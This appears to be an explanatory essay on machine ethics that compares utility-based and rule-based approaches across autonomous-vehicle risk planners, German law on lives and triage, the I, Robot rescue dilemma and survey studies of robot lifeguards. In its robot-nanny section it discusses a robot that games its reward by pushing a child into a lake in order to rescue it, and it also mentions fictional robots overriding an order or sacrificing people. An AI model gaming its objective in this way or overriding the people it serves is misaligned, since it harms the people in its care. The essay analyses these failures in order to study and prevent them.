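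Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison focuses on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard planner did. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one clearly lowered the risks to people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the risk to the car's passengers stayed similar. Pedestrians and cyclists gained more safety than the passengers lost, but they still faced higher risks.

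The planner's own model estimated these risks. In the simulated crashes, the harm to other road users was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to inaccuracies in the risk model and partly to the small number of crashes. The test shows that the formula can shift estimated risk from cyclists to the car, but not that equal weights are right or how real pedestrians would respond.

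Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, ran the planner again in 2,000 scenarios from the same collection, and it completed 70.7% of them. They then added a further term for total risk and improved the prediction network, which raised the completion rate to 78% and cut total harm by 19%. But harm to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users rose by 11%, and they suspect that the weight on total risk was too high. They made both changes at once, so their results do not show which one was responsible.

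More recent planners use the same ideas. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) builds the average, equality and worst-case terms into a system that learns to drive by trial and error. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) finds that the risk other road users face generally differs from the risk the car calculates for itself, and proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's point of view.

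### Ranked rules

Some planners rank their objectives instead of adding them up. Goodall criticises an early proposal in which the car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If a collision with another vehicle is likely, such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding it instead of braking and having a much milder crash.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) combines a ranking with probabilities. In its example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and a group of pedestrians is walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Violation of the rule against hitting pedestrians is measured as the square of the impact speed.

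| Option | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Squared speed at impact | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, one metre to the side | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently has the highest expected violation, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. The rule against hitting pedestrians comes first, keeping to the lane comes second, and traffic flow and comfort come last, with no ranking between them. Each rule also has a threshold below which violations do not count, so a tiny difference under the first rule doesn't override the other rules.

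If the designer tolerates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, the car keeps going, since that breaks no other rule. If the designer tolerates less, the car brakes hard, or moves to the side if the second threshold permits a metre. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best for every choice of thresholds. The example leaves out oncoming traffic, although the crash that inspired it, in Romania, involved a Tesla that hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen onto the road.

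A weighted sum gives similar results here. If each unit of violation counts as 1, the totals are 0.225 for keeping going, 3.52 for slowing gently, 27.25 for braking hard and 1 for moving to the side, so the car keeps going. It moves to the side once the weight on collisions exceeds about 4.4. The designer has to pick a number either way, but a threshold for the probability of a collision is probably easier to debate in public than a weight on squared speed.

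### Persons, animals and property

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) also ranked what a car should protect. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge, an auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under their rules, when a collision is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this can prevent injury to a person. If no person is in danger, highly developed animals should come before simple property damage. (Wongpiromsarn, by contrast, gives the safety of animals and of property as an example of two rules that one might leave unranked.)

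The commission had doubts about putting persons above property in every case, because property damage might also lead to injuries. A car might hit a road tanker and cause an oil spill, or cause damage that cuts off a city's electricity. The commission kept the rule because current technology can apply it and because the rule is likely to prevent the most harm in most cases.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave property damage out of their harm model because, they argue, personal injury must clearly come first. This gives property no weight at all, rather than a low weight. In an emergency, the planner would treat hitting a hedge or a shop window, or a dustbin or a dog, as equal if the people involved were equally safe. On an ordinary trip, a smoother ride lowers the cost, but sparing somebody's garden wall does not. The planner also counts only injuries from the collision itself, so it would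 leave out the further consequences of hitting the tanker.

The commission's rules permit self-driving cars that still cause some accidents, provided that the cars do less harm than human drivers. This comparison is the working standard for ordinary driving. The rules could also be read as forbidding any trade between risk and delay, since they give the protection of individuals precedence "over all other utilitarian considerations", but permitting some accidents counts against that reading.

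In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a European Commission expert group (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) advises a stricter comparison, in which no category of road user faces more risk from self-driving cars than from conventional driving. A new model that saved fifty passengers a year but killed five more cyclists would fail. Less congestion or pollution cannot make up for additional injuries. The standard applies to every new model and update, so a manufacturer may not average a dangerous version with a safe one. Within these limits, a planner may still weigh small risks against seconds of delay.

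Bonnefon and colleagues also want cars to reduce existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer more than their share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, cars should slow down near them or give them more space, as long as total harm to other road users does not rise. They treat a crash in which the car must hit somebody as an extreme case of the same task, and consider the car's behaviour in the crash acceptable if it distributed risk properly up to that point. Geisslinger and colleagues present their planner as the first to follow all 20 of the group's recommendations, but their simulation doesn't establish this because it includes no comparison with human drivers.

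### The helmet and the sturdy car

Minimising harm can penalise people for protecting themselves. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is less likely to suffer brain damage, so a car that minimises harm would hit that rider. If it had to choose between two other cars, it would hit the one with the better safety rating.

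A defender of minimising harm can answer that a policy of hitting the rider with the helmet would not minimise harm for long. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 motorcyclists crash in a city each year, and that the chance of a serious injury is 0.5 without a helmet and 0.3 with one. If cars had to choose between a rider with a helmet and one without five times a year, hitting the rider with the helmet would prevent one serious injury a year. If the policy led ten of the 1,000 riders to stop wearing helmets, it would cause two more. The defender can therefore conclude that cars should ignore helmets. This reply works only if riders hear about the policy and react to it, and a rider who was hit because he wore a helmet would have a complaint even if nobody else changed their habits.

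Goodall suggests keeping some information out of the decision. The harm model of Geisslinger and colleagues has no inputs for helmets, age or gender, although Goodall cites evidence that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a crash as a 20-year-old. The German commission forbids distinctions by age, gender or physical constitution. That rule does not cover helmets, but the commission accepts programming that minimises the number of victims only if it lowers everyone's risk equally, and steering towards people wearing helmets would not do so.

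A planner cannot ignore mass so easily, because mass largely determines who gets hurt. Suppose that a self-driving car weighing 1,500 kg must hit one of two vehicles at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, with one person in each vehicle. The invented constants from before give these harms:

| The car hits | Harm in the other vehicle | Harm in the self-driving car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
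| A small car (1,000 kg) | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| A heavy SUV (3,000 kg) | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

A planner that considered only other people would hit the SUV, as the sturdy-car objection predicts. The average, equality and worst-case terms all favour hitting the small car, so the person with less protection suffers for the sake of a lower total.

Goodall describes a milder version of this from another patent, in which a car between a truck and a small car moves slightly towards the small car, presumably because that crash would be less severe. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have a few more crashes and truck drivers a few fewer, and none of them would have agreed to it. Small cars are often cheap, so the extra crashes might fall mainly on people with low incomes. Goodall thinks the public might accept this if manufacturers explained and justified it. A designer who doesn't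 want to rely on public acceptance could keep the car in the middle of its lane unless a collision is imminent, and accept a slightly higher total risk.

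## A life against a life: saving the person with the better odds

A robot that always puts people before property still has to choose when two people need help and it can reach only one. The film *I, Robot* (2004) contains a much-discussed case. A crash has thrown two cars into a river. Del Spooner, a police detective, is sinking in one, and a twelve-year-old girl called Sarah is sinking in the other. A robot dives in. Spooner shouts at it to save the girl, but it pulls him out and she drowns. He later explains that the robot had put his chance of survival at 45% and hers at 11%. He thinks 11% was enough and that a human would have known it.

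### Forty-five per cent against eleven

Assume that the percentages are the chances of survival with the robot's help, and that whoever it leaves behind will certainly drown. Let the outcome in which both die score 0, Spooner's survival $m$ and the girl's survival $g$. Then

$$EU(\text{save Spooner})=0.45\,m,\qquad EU(\text{save the girl})=0.11\,g$$

and the robot goes to the girl only if

$$\frac{g}{m}>\frac{0.45}{0.11}\approx 4.1$$

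so her survival must count more than about 4.1 times as much as his. The robot in the film apparently counts each survival as 1. None of the four axioms requires this, and a designer could have chosen other utilities. The table assumes, for the third row, that Spooner has 45 years left to live and the girl 70.

| What the robot counts | Save Spooner | Save the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Each survival as 1 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
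| A child's survival as 2 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Years of life | 20.3 | 7.7 |
| A child's survival as 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If the robot counted years of life instead of lives, it would save the girl only if Spooner had fewer than about 17 years left. It would also save her if it valued a child's survival five times as much as a man's, but it would then prefer a 21% chance of saving a girl to saving a man for certain, and many people who side with Spooner might not want that.

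Spooner may have a different rule in mind, that the robot should save a child first as long as she has a real chance. Suppose a real chance means at least 10%, and below that the robot tries to save whoever has the better odds. It would choose an 11% chance of saving a girl over a 100% chance of saving a man, which requires her survival to count more than nine times as much as his. But it would choose a 10% chance of saving the man over a 9% chance of saving her, which requires her survival to count less than 1.2 times as much. No utilities for the two survivals produce both choices, so a designer who wanted this rule would have to add it as a hard constraint.

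The calculation also depends on what would happen without the robot. If Spooner had a 35% chance of getting out by himself, going to him would add only 10 percentage points to his chances, while going to the girl would add 11 to hers. A robot that valued their lives equally should then have gone to her.

The film's robot ignored Spooner's order to save the girl, which is a better objection to it than the value it puts on children. If he meant the order, he preferred her 11% chance of survival to his own 45%, and presumably so did she. Harsanyi's weighted sum, with positive weights, favours any option that everyone affected prefers, so a robot that added up their preferences would have gone to the girl. The film's robot went by the odds of survival instead. A designer might hesitate to let a robot act on what a drowning man shouts, but a person can usually give up his place in a queue for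 rescue, and expected-utility theory allows a robot to respect that choice.

### Lives that may not be compared

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, who object to judging decisions by consequences alone, also discuss the scene and would not accept any of the rows in the table. They hold that the right to life is absolute, meaning that one may not compare it with other goods, such as economic advantages, or with other people's lives. Any method of optimising has to compare such things to add them up. They argue that a democratic constitution exists to secure each individual's rights, and that benefits to third parties, however large, cannot make up for violating them. On their view, a machine that optimises over lives therefore conflicts with the constitutional order, even if it saves more people. They say we must therefore accept dilemmas in which a person incurs guilt whatever he does.

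They quote with approval Spooner's view that human beings do not optimise. But their ban on comparing lives also excludes the most obvious reason for saving the girl, which is that she is a child with most of her life ahead of her. They reject weighing the life expectancies of accident victims of different ages. The ban therefore rules out the robot's reason for saving Spooner but gives no reason to save the girl instead.

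The robot must still act, because if it does nothing, both people drown. A rule such as "go to the nearest car" avoids comparing lives, but somebody has to choose that rule too, knowing that it will save fewer people. Accepting that the situation is a dilemma may explain why Spooner feels guilty for years, and why somebody owes the girl's parents more than an account of the odds, but it does not tell a designer what to program. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld stress that a machine only carries out rules people gave it, so any guilt would belong to people who had months to think about the question. For cars, they prefer assistance systems that leave a driver responsible, but a robot diving into a river may have no human operator who could decide in time.

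Their argument draws on an objection that the American philosopher John Rawls made to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls wrote that utilitarianism extends to a whole society the way one person sensibly chooses for himself, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons, which philosophers call the separateness of persons. A patient choosing between a treatment with a 45% chance of success and one with an 11% chance should take the better one, and she loses nothing by it. The robot in the river treats Spooner and the girl as if they were that single patient, but they are two people, and his better odds do not compensate her.

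This fairly describes what the girl loses. But it applies equally to Spooner if the robot saves her instead, so it does not show that she has the stronger claim.

The American philosopher John Taurek went further in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). In his example, one person needs the whole of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between the one and the five. He denied that five deaths are in themselves worse than one, because each death is a loss to the person who dies and nobody suffers all five. He also argued that if the one person owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone, and that a stranger who gave it to him would do no wrong either.

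Taurek's argument is about numbers of people, but in the river there is one person on each side, so we can compare what each stands to lose without adding anything up. If the robot leaves Spooner, he loses a 45% chance of living, and if it leaves the girl, she loses an 11% chance. On that comparison his claim is stronger, even for someone who thinks that numbers never count. To reject this, one has to say that only the life at stake matters, which is the same for both, and that the odds of saving it are irrelevant, which is hard to believe when the odds are 99% and 1%.

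Someone who knew that she would be in one of the two cars, but not which, should also want a robot that follows the odds. She would have a 22.5% chance of surviving with that robot, compared with 5.5% with one that always goes to the person with the worse odds. This argument is weaker for people who know that their odds will usually be worse, for example because of a chronic illness.

### The hijacked aircraft

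German constitutional law gives Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's position some support. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court declared void a law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The court held that the federal parliament had no power to pass the law, and that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save others.

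Suppose there are 100 innocent people on board and 1,000 in the target building, and a 1% chance that the passengers overpower the hijackers and everyone lives. Leaving out the hijackers, shooting the plane down kills 100 people, while waiting leads to 0.99 × 1,100 = 1,089 deaths on average. The court's reasoning rules out shooting the plane down however many people are in the building. The court rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed in any case, since the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last. It added that the authorities would usually be acting on uncertain information, and so could seldom know that the passengers were doomed.

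The ruling is about killing, however, and the robot in the river kills nobody. The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished killing by the state from the state's duty to protect people from others. The state has wide discretion in how it meets that duty, provided that it uses only constitutional means. Nothing in this forbids a rescuer from choosing the person with the better odds. The court's statement that every human life has equal value fits a robot that scores each survival as 1, but fits badly with one that counts the years a person has left.

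Another part of the film is closer to the aircraft case. *There Is No “I” in “Robot”* (2011), a chapter on robots and utilitarianism, discusses VIKI, the computer that controls the robots. VIKI reinterprets a law against harming any human being as a law about humanity as a whole, and concludes that it must sacrifice some people to protect the rest. A hard constraint against killing can forbid VIKI's plan and still let a rescue robot save the person with the better odds.

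### Intensive care

When ventilators or intensive-care beds run short, doctors compare patients' chances of survival, and for a few years German law required them to. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled, on a complaint by people with severe disabilities, that the legislature had to protect disabled people when such treatment was scarce. In December 2022 parliament added section 5c to the Protection Against Infection Act. According to the Library of Congress in *Germany* (2025), the section applied to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease. Doctors had to decide solely by patients' current and short-term probability of survival, and could not consider disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

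This is close to the film robot's utility function, which assigns 1 to each survival and nothing to the years that follow. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of surviving and would then live three years, while another has a 50% chance and would live forty. Under Section 5c, the first patient would get the bed. A robot that counted years would give it to the second patient, who has 20 expected years compared with the first patient's 1.8.

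The section departed from maximising survivals in one respect. Once a patient had a ventilator, doctors could not take it away for somebody with better odds. A robot that only counted survivals would move the ventilator from a patient with an 11% chance to a new arrival with a 45% chance, just as it would have chosen the second patient if both had arrived together. The law treated the two situations differently, presumably because removing a ventilator is closer to killing than not providing one. A designer can build in this distinction by adding a constraint or by making who had the ventilator first part of each outcome's description.

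Survival odds can also bring back the criteria that the section excluded, because a disability or frailty may itself lower a patient's chance of surviving. If patients in one group have a 40% chance and those in another 50%, a rule that always follows the odds gives the scarce bed to the second group every time the two compete, and the first group goes untreated because of a modest difference in prognosis.

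After doctors complained about section 5c, the Constitutional Court declared it void in an order published on 4 November 2025. According to the Library of Congress, the court found that the section interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass the law such interference requires. The court did not examine whether the content of the rule was constitutional, so it did not rule against comparing survival chances. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to void the section.

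The duty to protect disabled people remains, and the states can pass their own rules. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree immediately on uniform rules against discrimination. Later that month, the Berlin Senate (2025), the city-state's government, said it would work with the other states on coordinated rules.

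So triage is good evidence against the claim that a constitutional democracy cannot tolerate any comparison between lives. German legislators wrote such a comparison into law to protect a vulnerable group. But their comparison left out most of what a general utility function could include.

### Judging a robot lifeguard

Psychologists have tested whether people want robots to choose by the number of lives saved. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues reported how people judged a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. According to *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), participants blamed the human more for sacrificing the one person than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally for either. They rated the robot's choice as more wrong if it did nothing, and the human's as more wrong if he acted.

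In such cases, sparing the one person also means standing by, so people who want a robot to act may want it to save the greater number or may just dislike a robot that does nothing. Sundvall and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making every option a rescue. In their story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and a lifeguard can save either the fisherman or the pair. They ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total, and a web survey with the Finnish public broadcaster that drew about 19,000 answers to each question.

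In the opening experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated a robot about one point higher on a seven-point scale for saving the fisherman than for saving the two drunks (d = 0.60, where 0.5 is conventionally medium). For a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and could have been due to chance. In the web survey, which covered only a robot, the gap was far larger, with 6.3 for saving the fisherman and 2.9 for saving the drunks. When an engine fault had caused the crash and nobody was to blame, saving the two scored 5.1 and saving the one scored 4.9. That is surprisingly little support for counting lives, but visitors to the website chose whether to answer, and everyone saw the version with the drunks first.

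Later experiments varied who was to blame and compared the android robot with a human lifeguard. The table gives the difference in how acceptable people found the same choice.

| Participants | The lifeguard saves | Robot's rating below the human's | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 912 English speakers | One drunk, leaving two innocent people | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 912 English speakers | Two drunks, leaving one innocent person | 0.06 | 0.02 |
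| 811 Czechs | One drunk, leaving two innocent people | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 811 Czechs | Two drunks, leaving one innocent person | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 915 English speakers | One person, with blame equal | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 915 English speakers | Two people, with blame equal | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The differences in the second and last rows are too small to distinguish from zero. People judged the robot more harshly than the human mainly when its choice broke a rule they cared about, and hardly at all when it did what they wanted. When those in danger were equally to blame, people clearly preferred saving two to saving one, whether the lifeguard was a robot or a human. Across the experiments, though, the innocence of those in danger mattered more to people than the number saved.

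A robot that followed these judgements would have to score each drunk's survival at less than half the fisherman's. Expected-utility theory allows this, but section 5c made no exception for patients who had brought their illness on themselves, and such a score is hard to reconcile with the equal value of every life. The German court treated hijackers differently from their passengers because hijackers are attacking others and can stop at any moment. Neither is true of a drunk who is already in the water.

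None of the experiments varied the chances of survival, so they don't show how many people agree with Spooner about the 11%. But if most people believe that children come first, the pattern in the table suggests that they would blame a robot that saved the man more than a human lifeguard who did the same.

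## The robot nanny that pushes a child into a lake

The robot in *I, Robot* dives in after an accident it did not cause. But a robot that gains utility each time it saves a person also has a reason to cause accidents. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that gains a lot of utility for saving a child's life and loses a little if the child gets wet. If it is confident that it can rescue the child, its expected utility is highest when it pushes the child into a lake and then saves them.

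In this example, on a scale from −1 to 1, a moment with the child in the water scores −0.2, and a moment when the robot has just rescued the child scores 0.5. The −0.2 is small because a child in the water might not drown. Leaving the child alone scores 0. A push followed by a rescue totals 0.3, and ten rounds total 3.

Yun and colleagues assume that the rescue succeeds, and they leave uncertainty to later work. Adding it does not help much. Suppose the rescue fails with probability $q$ and a drowned child scores −1, the lowest score on the scale. Then

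$$EU(\text{push})=-0.2+0.5(1-q)-q=0.3-1.5q$$

which is above 0 whenever $q$ is below 0.2. The robot would push the child in even if the child then had a 19% chance of drowning.

### Scoring the whole sequence

Yun and colleagues keep these scores for single moments but look for a better way to combine them. One rule takes the average. A second rule, for blame, adds up only the negative scores, leaving out the opening moment (presumably because the robot may not have caused the situation it starts in), and divides by the number of negative moments. A third rule works like the second but gives repeated states less weight, dividing each negative score by the number of times the same state has occurred so far.

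| What happens | Average | Blame | Blame, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the water, rescue | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Child in the water, rescue, push, rescue | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Child in the water, rescue, push, rescue, push | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Child in the water, robot goes home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

A repeated push and rescue has the same average as a single rescue, 0.15, so the robot has no reason to avoid the extra push. The problem is worse if the child starts on dry land, which doesn't happen in any of the table's sequences, because each further push and rescue then raises the average. With 0 for that first moment, the average is 0.1 after one push and rescue and 0.12 after two, and it approaches 0.15 as the robot continues.

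Both blame rules penalize a second push in the table. They also deter the first push if the child starts on dry land, since any push then scores below 0. But once the robot has pushed the child in from dry land, neither rule penalizes a second push. Under the plain blame rule, the score stays at −0.2, because two pushes score −0.4 divided by 2. Under the discounted rule, the second push raises the score from −0.2 to −0.15, so a robot that has knocked a child in by accident can improve its score by pushing the child in again on purpose. Yun and colleagues report that later events can never make up for earlier bad ones under either blame rule, but their printed formulas do not guarantee this.

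They list nine properties that a good rule might have. None of their three rules has "increasing losses", the property that each further bad event should bring a larger loss than the last. If the child is in the water at the start, the plain blame rule gives a loss of 0.1 for the first push, 0.033 for the second and less than 0.002 for the tenth. (The inequality printed for this property has its sign reversed, but all three rules fail either version.) It is not obvious that a rule should have this property, since a tenth push is about as bad for the child as the first. Losses also could not keep increasing on a scale that stops at −1.

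### The formula or the numbers

The nanny pushes the child because it gets 0.5 for a child it has rescued and nothing for a child who never fell in, although both are equally safe. If a safe child scores 0 in both cases, a push and a rescue add up to −0.2, and the robot leaves the child alone. It still rescues a child who slips, because every further moment in the water lowers the score by 0.2 and the child may drown. A designer who prefers to score events can make the penalty for a child entering the water as large as the reward for getting the child out, so that the robot gains nothing by pushing a child in and then rescuing it.

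The formula is also open to question. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls a utility function additive if it is a sum of separate "subvalues", such as 1 for the size of a flat, 2 for its central location and −1 for its rent. The axioms do not require additivity, just as they did not require headaches to add up, so an afternoon at the lake can be a single outcome whose utility is not the sum of its moments. The blame rules are themselves non-additive utility functions. Yun and colleagues have therefore found a fault in one common way of building utility functions, not in the maximisation of expected utility.

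Even with corrected numbers, the nanny would sometimes knock a child into the lake. Suppose two children are running towards a rotten jetty, and the nanny can reach them in time only by barging past a third child and knocking her into the water. One child in the lake counts as a loss of 0.2 and two as a loss of 0.4, so the nanny knocks her in. Many people would say that a nanny may not do that, even to keep two other children dry. Their objection is to what the robot did, so it can't be captured by scores that measure only how wet the children are.

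### Duties as part of the outcome

One answer is to treat the whole course of events as the outcome. Hibbard describes a robot that acts and then observes at each time step, so that its history up to step $t$ is

$$h=(a_1,o_1,\dots,a_t,o_t)$$

where the $a$'s are its actions and the $o$'s its observations. He calls this the most general definition of an outcome, because the robot has no other information about what has happened. A history that contains a push differs from one in which the child slipped, and the designer can subtract 10 for every push. The nanny then lets the two children fall in and pulls them out afterwards.

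Hibbard settles conflicts between rules by scoring histories on the number and severity of the rules the robot breaks. His example is a robot police officer watching a hitman aim at a victim. The First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, so it counts against both shooting the hitman and holding fire. Hibbard scores the nine possible outcomes from 0, if both people die, to 1, if neither is shot. With his probabilities, shooting at the hitman has an expected utility of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots.

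These scores cover only who gets hurt. To add a duty not to shoot people, a designer could deduct an amount from the score of every history in which the robot fires. The robot would then hold fire if the deduction exceeded 0.404. If the deduction applied only when the hitman died, which has a probability of 0.7, it would have to exceed 0.577. The designer must therefore decide how strong the duty is and whether it concerns the act or its result.

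A robot nanny could also get round a penalty for pushing by leaving a ball at the end of the jetty to lure the child. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores such intentions. Hibbard replies that we know people's intentions only from what they say and do. Words and actions can be part of a history, so a utility function can penalise the preparations too. But someone still has to describe every way of luring a child into danger. Hibbard doubts that people can state their values adequately as rules, and would have machines learn them statistically.

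Others have tried to define the missing ideas directly. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) base their definitions on an agent's probabilities and utilities, but concede that agents do not have complete sets of either and that people would disagree about which ones a reasonable person should have. People also usually assign blame after an act, which does not help a robot that has yet to choose. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) therefore has the robot predict which outcomes it would be responsible for under each strategy.

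Hibbard claims that a utility function can represent any ethics that ranks possible histories completely and transitively. The proof uses a numbered list of all finite histories, which exists because actions and observations come from finite sets. The first history on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and the utility of a history is the total weight of all histories worse than it. If $g$ is worse than $h$, then everything worse than $g$ is also worse than $h$, and $g$ adds its own weight to $h$'s total, so $h$ has the higher utility.

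Suppose there are only three histories, listed from best to worst: the child stays dry, the child slips and the nanny rescues her, and the nanny pushes her in and rescues her. Their utilities are 3/8, 1/8 and 0. If the list runs from worst to best instead, staying dry has utility 3/4, the slip 1/2 and the push 0. The ranking is the same, but a robot with the first set of utilities prefers an even gamble between the best and worst histories to the middle one, and a robot with the second set does not. As with the vase and the spilled drink, the ranking alone does not determine choices under uncertainty.

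Scoring whole histories can even produce an absolute ban on pushing without infinite numbers. For example, every history without a push could score between 0.5 and 1, and every history with one between 0 and 0.4. Any history with a push is then worse than any history without one, so a robot that can avoid pushing anyone always will. This differs from a ban on any risk of a death, which conflicts with the continuity axiom. The robot knows for certain whether it is about to push, but it can almost never be certain that nobody will die.

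### When any behaviour fits

As with the organ transplants, the drawback of this flexibility is that almost any conduct maximises expected utility under some assignment of numbers. Even a nanny that pushes a child into the lake every afternoon maximises expected utility if that history scores 1 and every other history 0.

The independence axiom loses much of its force too. It concerns options that share a possible outcome, and Hibbard points out that two different actions can never lead to the same history, because each history includes the action. (A designer can use the same device to write fairness into outcomes.)

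A defender can answer that someone has to set a robot's utilities before it leaves the factory, and that those utilities then determine what it does. This is a good answer, but it makes expected utility only a precise way to write down an ethical view, which the designer has to get from somewhere else.

Some moral views are also hard to express as a utility function. Suppose a second, faulty robot is about to push five children into the lake, and the nanny can stop it only by pushing in one child itself. If the nanny's utility function counts everybody's pushes, the nanny pushes the child, but if it counts only the nanny's own, the nanny refuses, as a duty not to push requires. In the second case, each robot has a different utility function, even if they run the same software, and these functions rank the outcomes differently. This makes it difficult to interpret utility as a measure of what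 is objectively good, as Broome does.

Duties that bind at a particular moment are harder to represent in a utility function. Suppose the nanny has promised a girl named Ada that it will stay until her mother comes. If it leaves now to recharge, it can keep promises to two other children tomorrow that it would otherwise have to break. If its utility function deducts 1 for each broken promise, it will leave. Someone who thinks the promise to Ada binds the nanny now, whatever promises it could keep later, might deduct 3 for a promise broken today. But tomorrow the nanny would have to deduct 3 for promises broken tomorrow and only 1 for those broken the day after. No single set of utilities for histories does this. The nanny would need a new utility function every day, and today's function could give it a reason to stop itself from following tomorrow's.

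### Alice, Bob and trust

Parents will leave a child only with a nanny they trust. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers argues that agents who maximise their own utility destroy trust, and he illustrates this with a game in the lecture slides *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?* Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. Alice can keep her money or invest it with Bob. If she invests, Bob turns the combined 15 dollars into 40, then decides whether to split the money equally or keep it all.

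| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice withholds her money | 10 | 5 |
| Alice invests and Bob shares | 20 | 20 |
| Alice invests and Bob keeps everything | 0 | 40 |

If utility is just one's own dollars, Bob does better by keeping 40 than by sharing. Alice can work this out, so she withholds her money. They end up with 15 dollars between them, although sharing would have left both better off. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing only their own choice. Kuipers notes that ordinary people usually do better than this in such games.

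*How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) bases a general argument on games of this kind. To trust others is to accept being vulnerable to them because one expects them to behave well. Cooperation depends on trust, and societies use moral rules to encourage people to be trustworthy. An agent that maximises its own reward exploits anyone who is vulnerable, and people soon stop cooperating with it. If robots share the same software, the behaviour of one is evidence about all the others, so parents who heard that one robot nanny had pushed a child into a lake would have reason to distrust every nanny of that model.

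The obvious reply is that this argument applies only to selfish utilities, not to the rule of maximising expected utility. Bob could care about Alice too, but whether he then shares depends on how his utility function counts their money. If his utility is the sum of everyone's dollars, he is indifferent, because the total is 40 whether he shares or not. If it is the sum of the square roots of their dollars, on the ground that a dollar matters more to someone who has few, sharing scores about 8.9 and keeping scores 6.3, so he shares. He would also share if his utility were his own dollars minus a penalty of more than 20 for betraying someone who had trusted him. Alice can remain selfish, and she should invest if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to share.

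Even a selfish Bob may share if the game is repeated. If they play every month and Alice never invests with him again after he cheats her, sharing gives him 20 dollars a month, while cheating gives him 40 once and 5 a month after that. He does better by sharing if he values a dollar next month at more than about 57% of a dollar now. Kuipers considers such models inadequate for real decisions because they assume simplified conditions, such as endless repetition of one game.

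A utilitarian calculation can also account for trust. Kuipers (2016), in *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots*, discusses a surgeon who could kill a healthy man, already sedated for a colonoscopy, and use his organs to save five patients. Kuipers argues that if medical ethics approved of this, people would avoid colonoscopies and die of undetected cancer. If one colonoscopy in 1,000 prevents a death (an invented figure), the gain of four lives disappears once 4,000 people stay away. Expected utility can therefore protect the patient, but only if people find out about such killings. A surgeon who was sure of keeping the secret would calculate that killing him was the better choice, whereas a penalty written into the history would apply even if nobody found out.

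### What a robot can compute

Kuipers accepts that utilities can in principle express concern for everyone's welfare or a dislike of inequality, but he argues that such functions are difficult to implement, so designers usually settle for the agent's own reward. Simple goals can go wrong much as the nanny's did. He mentions the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which a care robot helps an old man return to his career as a jewel thief because stealing keeps him active and healthy.

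A robot nanny that sees a child slip has no time to calculate expected utilities well, which is slow even for experts. According to Kuipers, analysing a single medical decision involves listing the outcomes, searching the literature for probabilities, interviewing the patient at length to find the utilities, and then checking how much errors in the estimates could change the answer.

Kuipers would therefore have robots act on stored cases. Each case records a situation, an action, the resulting situation and a verdict of good or bad. The robot finds the cases most like its current one and adapts what was done in the good ones. When many similar cases agree, it condenses them into a rule, such as never pushing a child into water. Later, when it has time, it works out whether its decision had good consequences and stores the new case. Kuipers admits that rules always have exceptions, and a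 nanny might be right to push a child into shallow water to save her from a falling branch. He expects a robot with enough varied cases to learn such distinctions.

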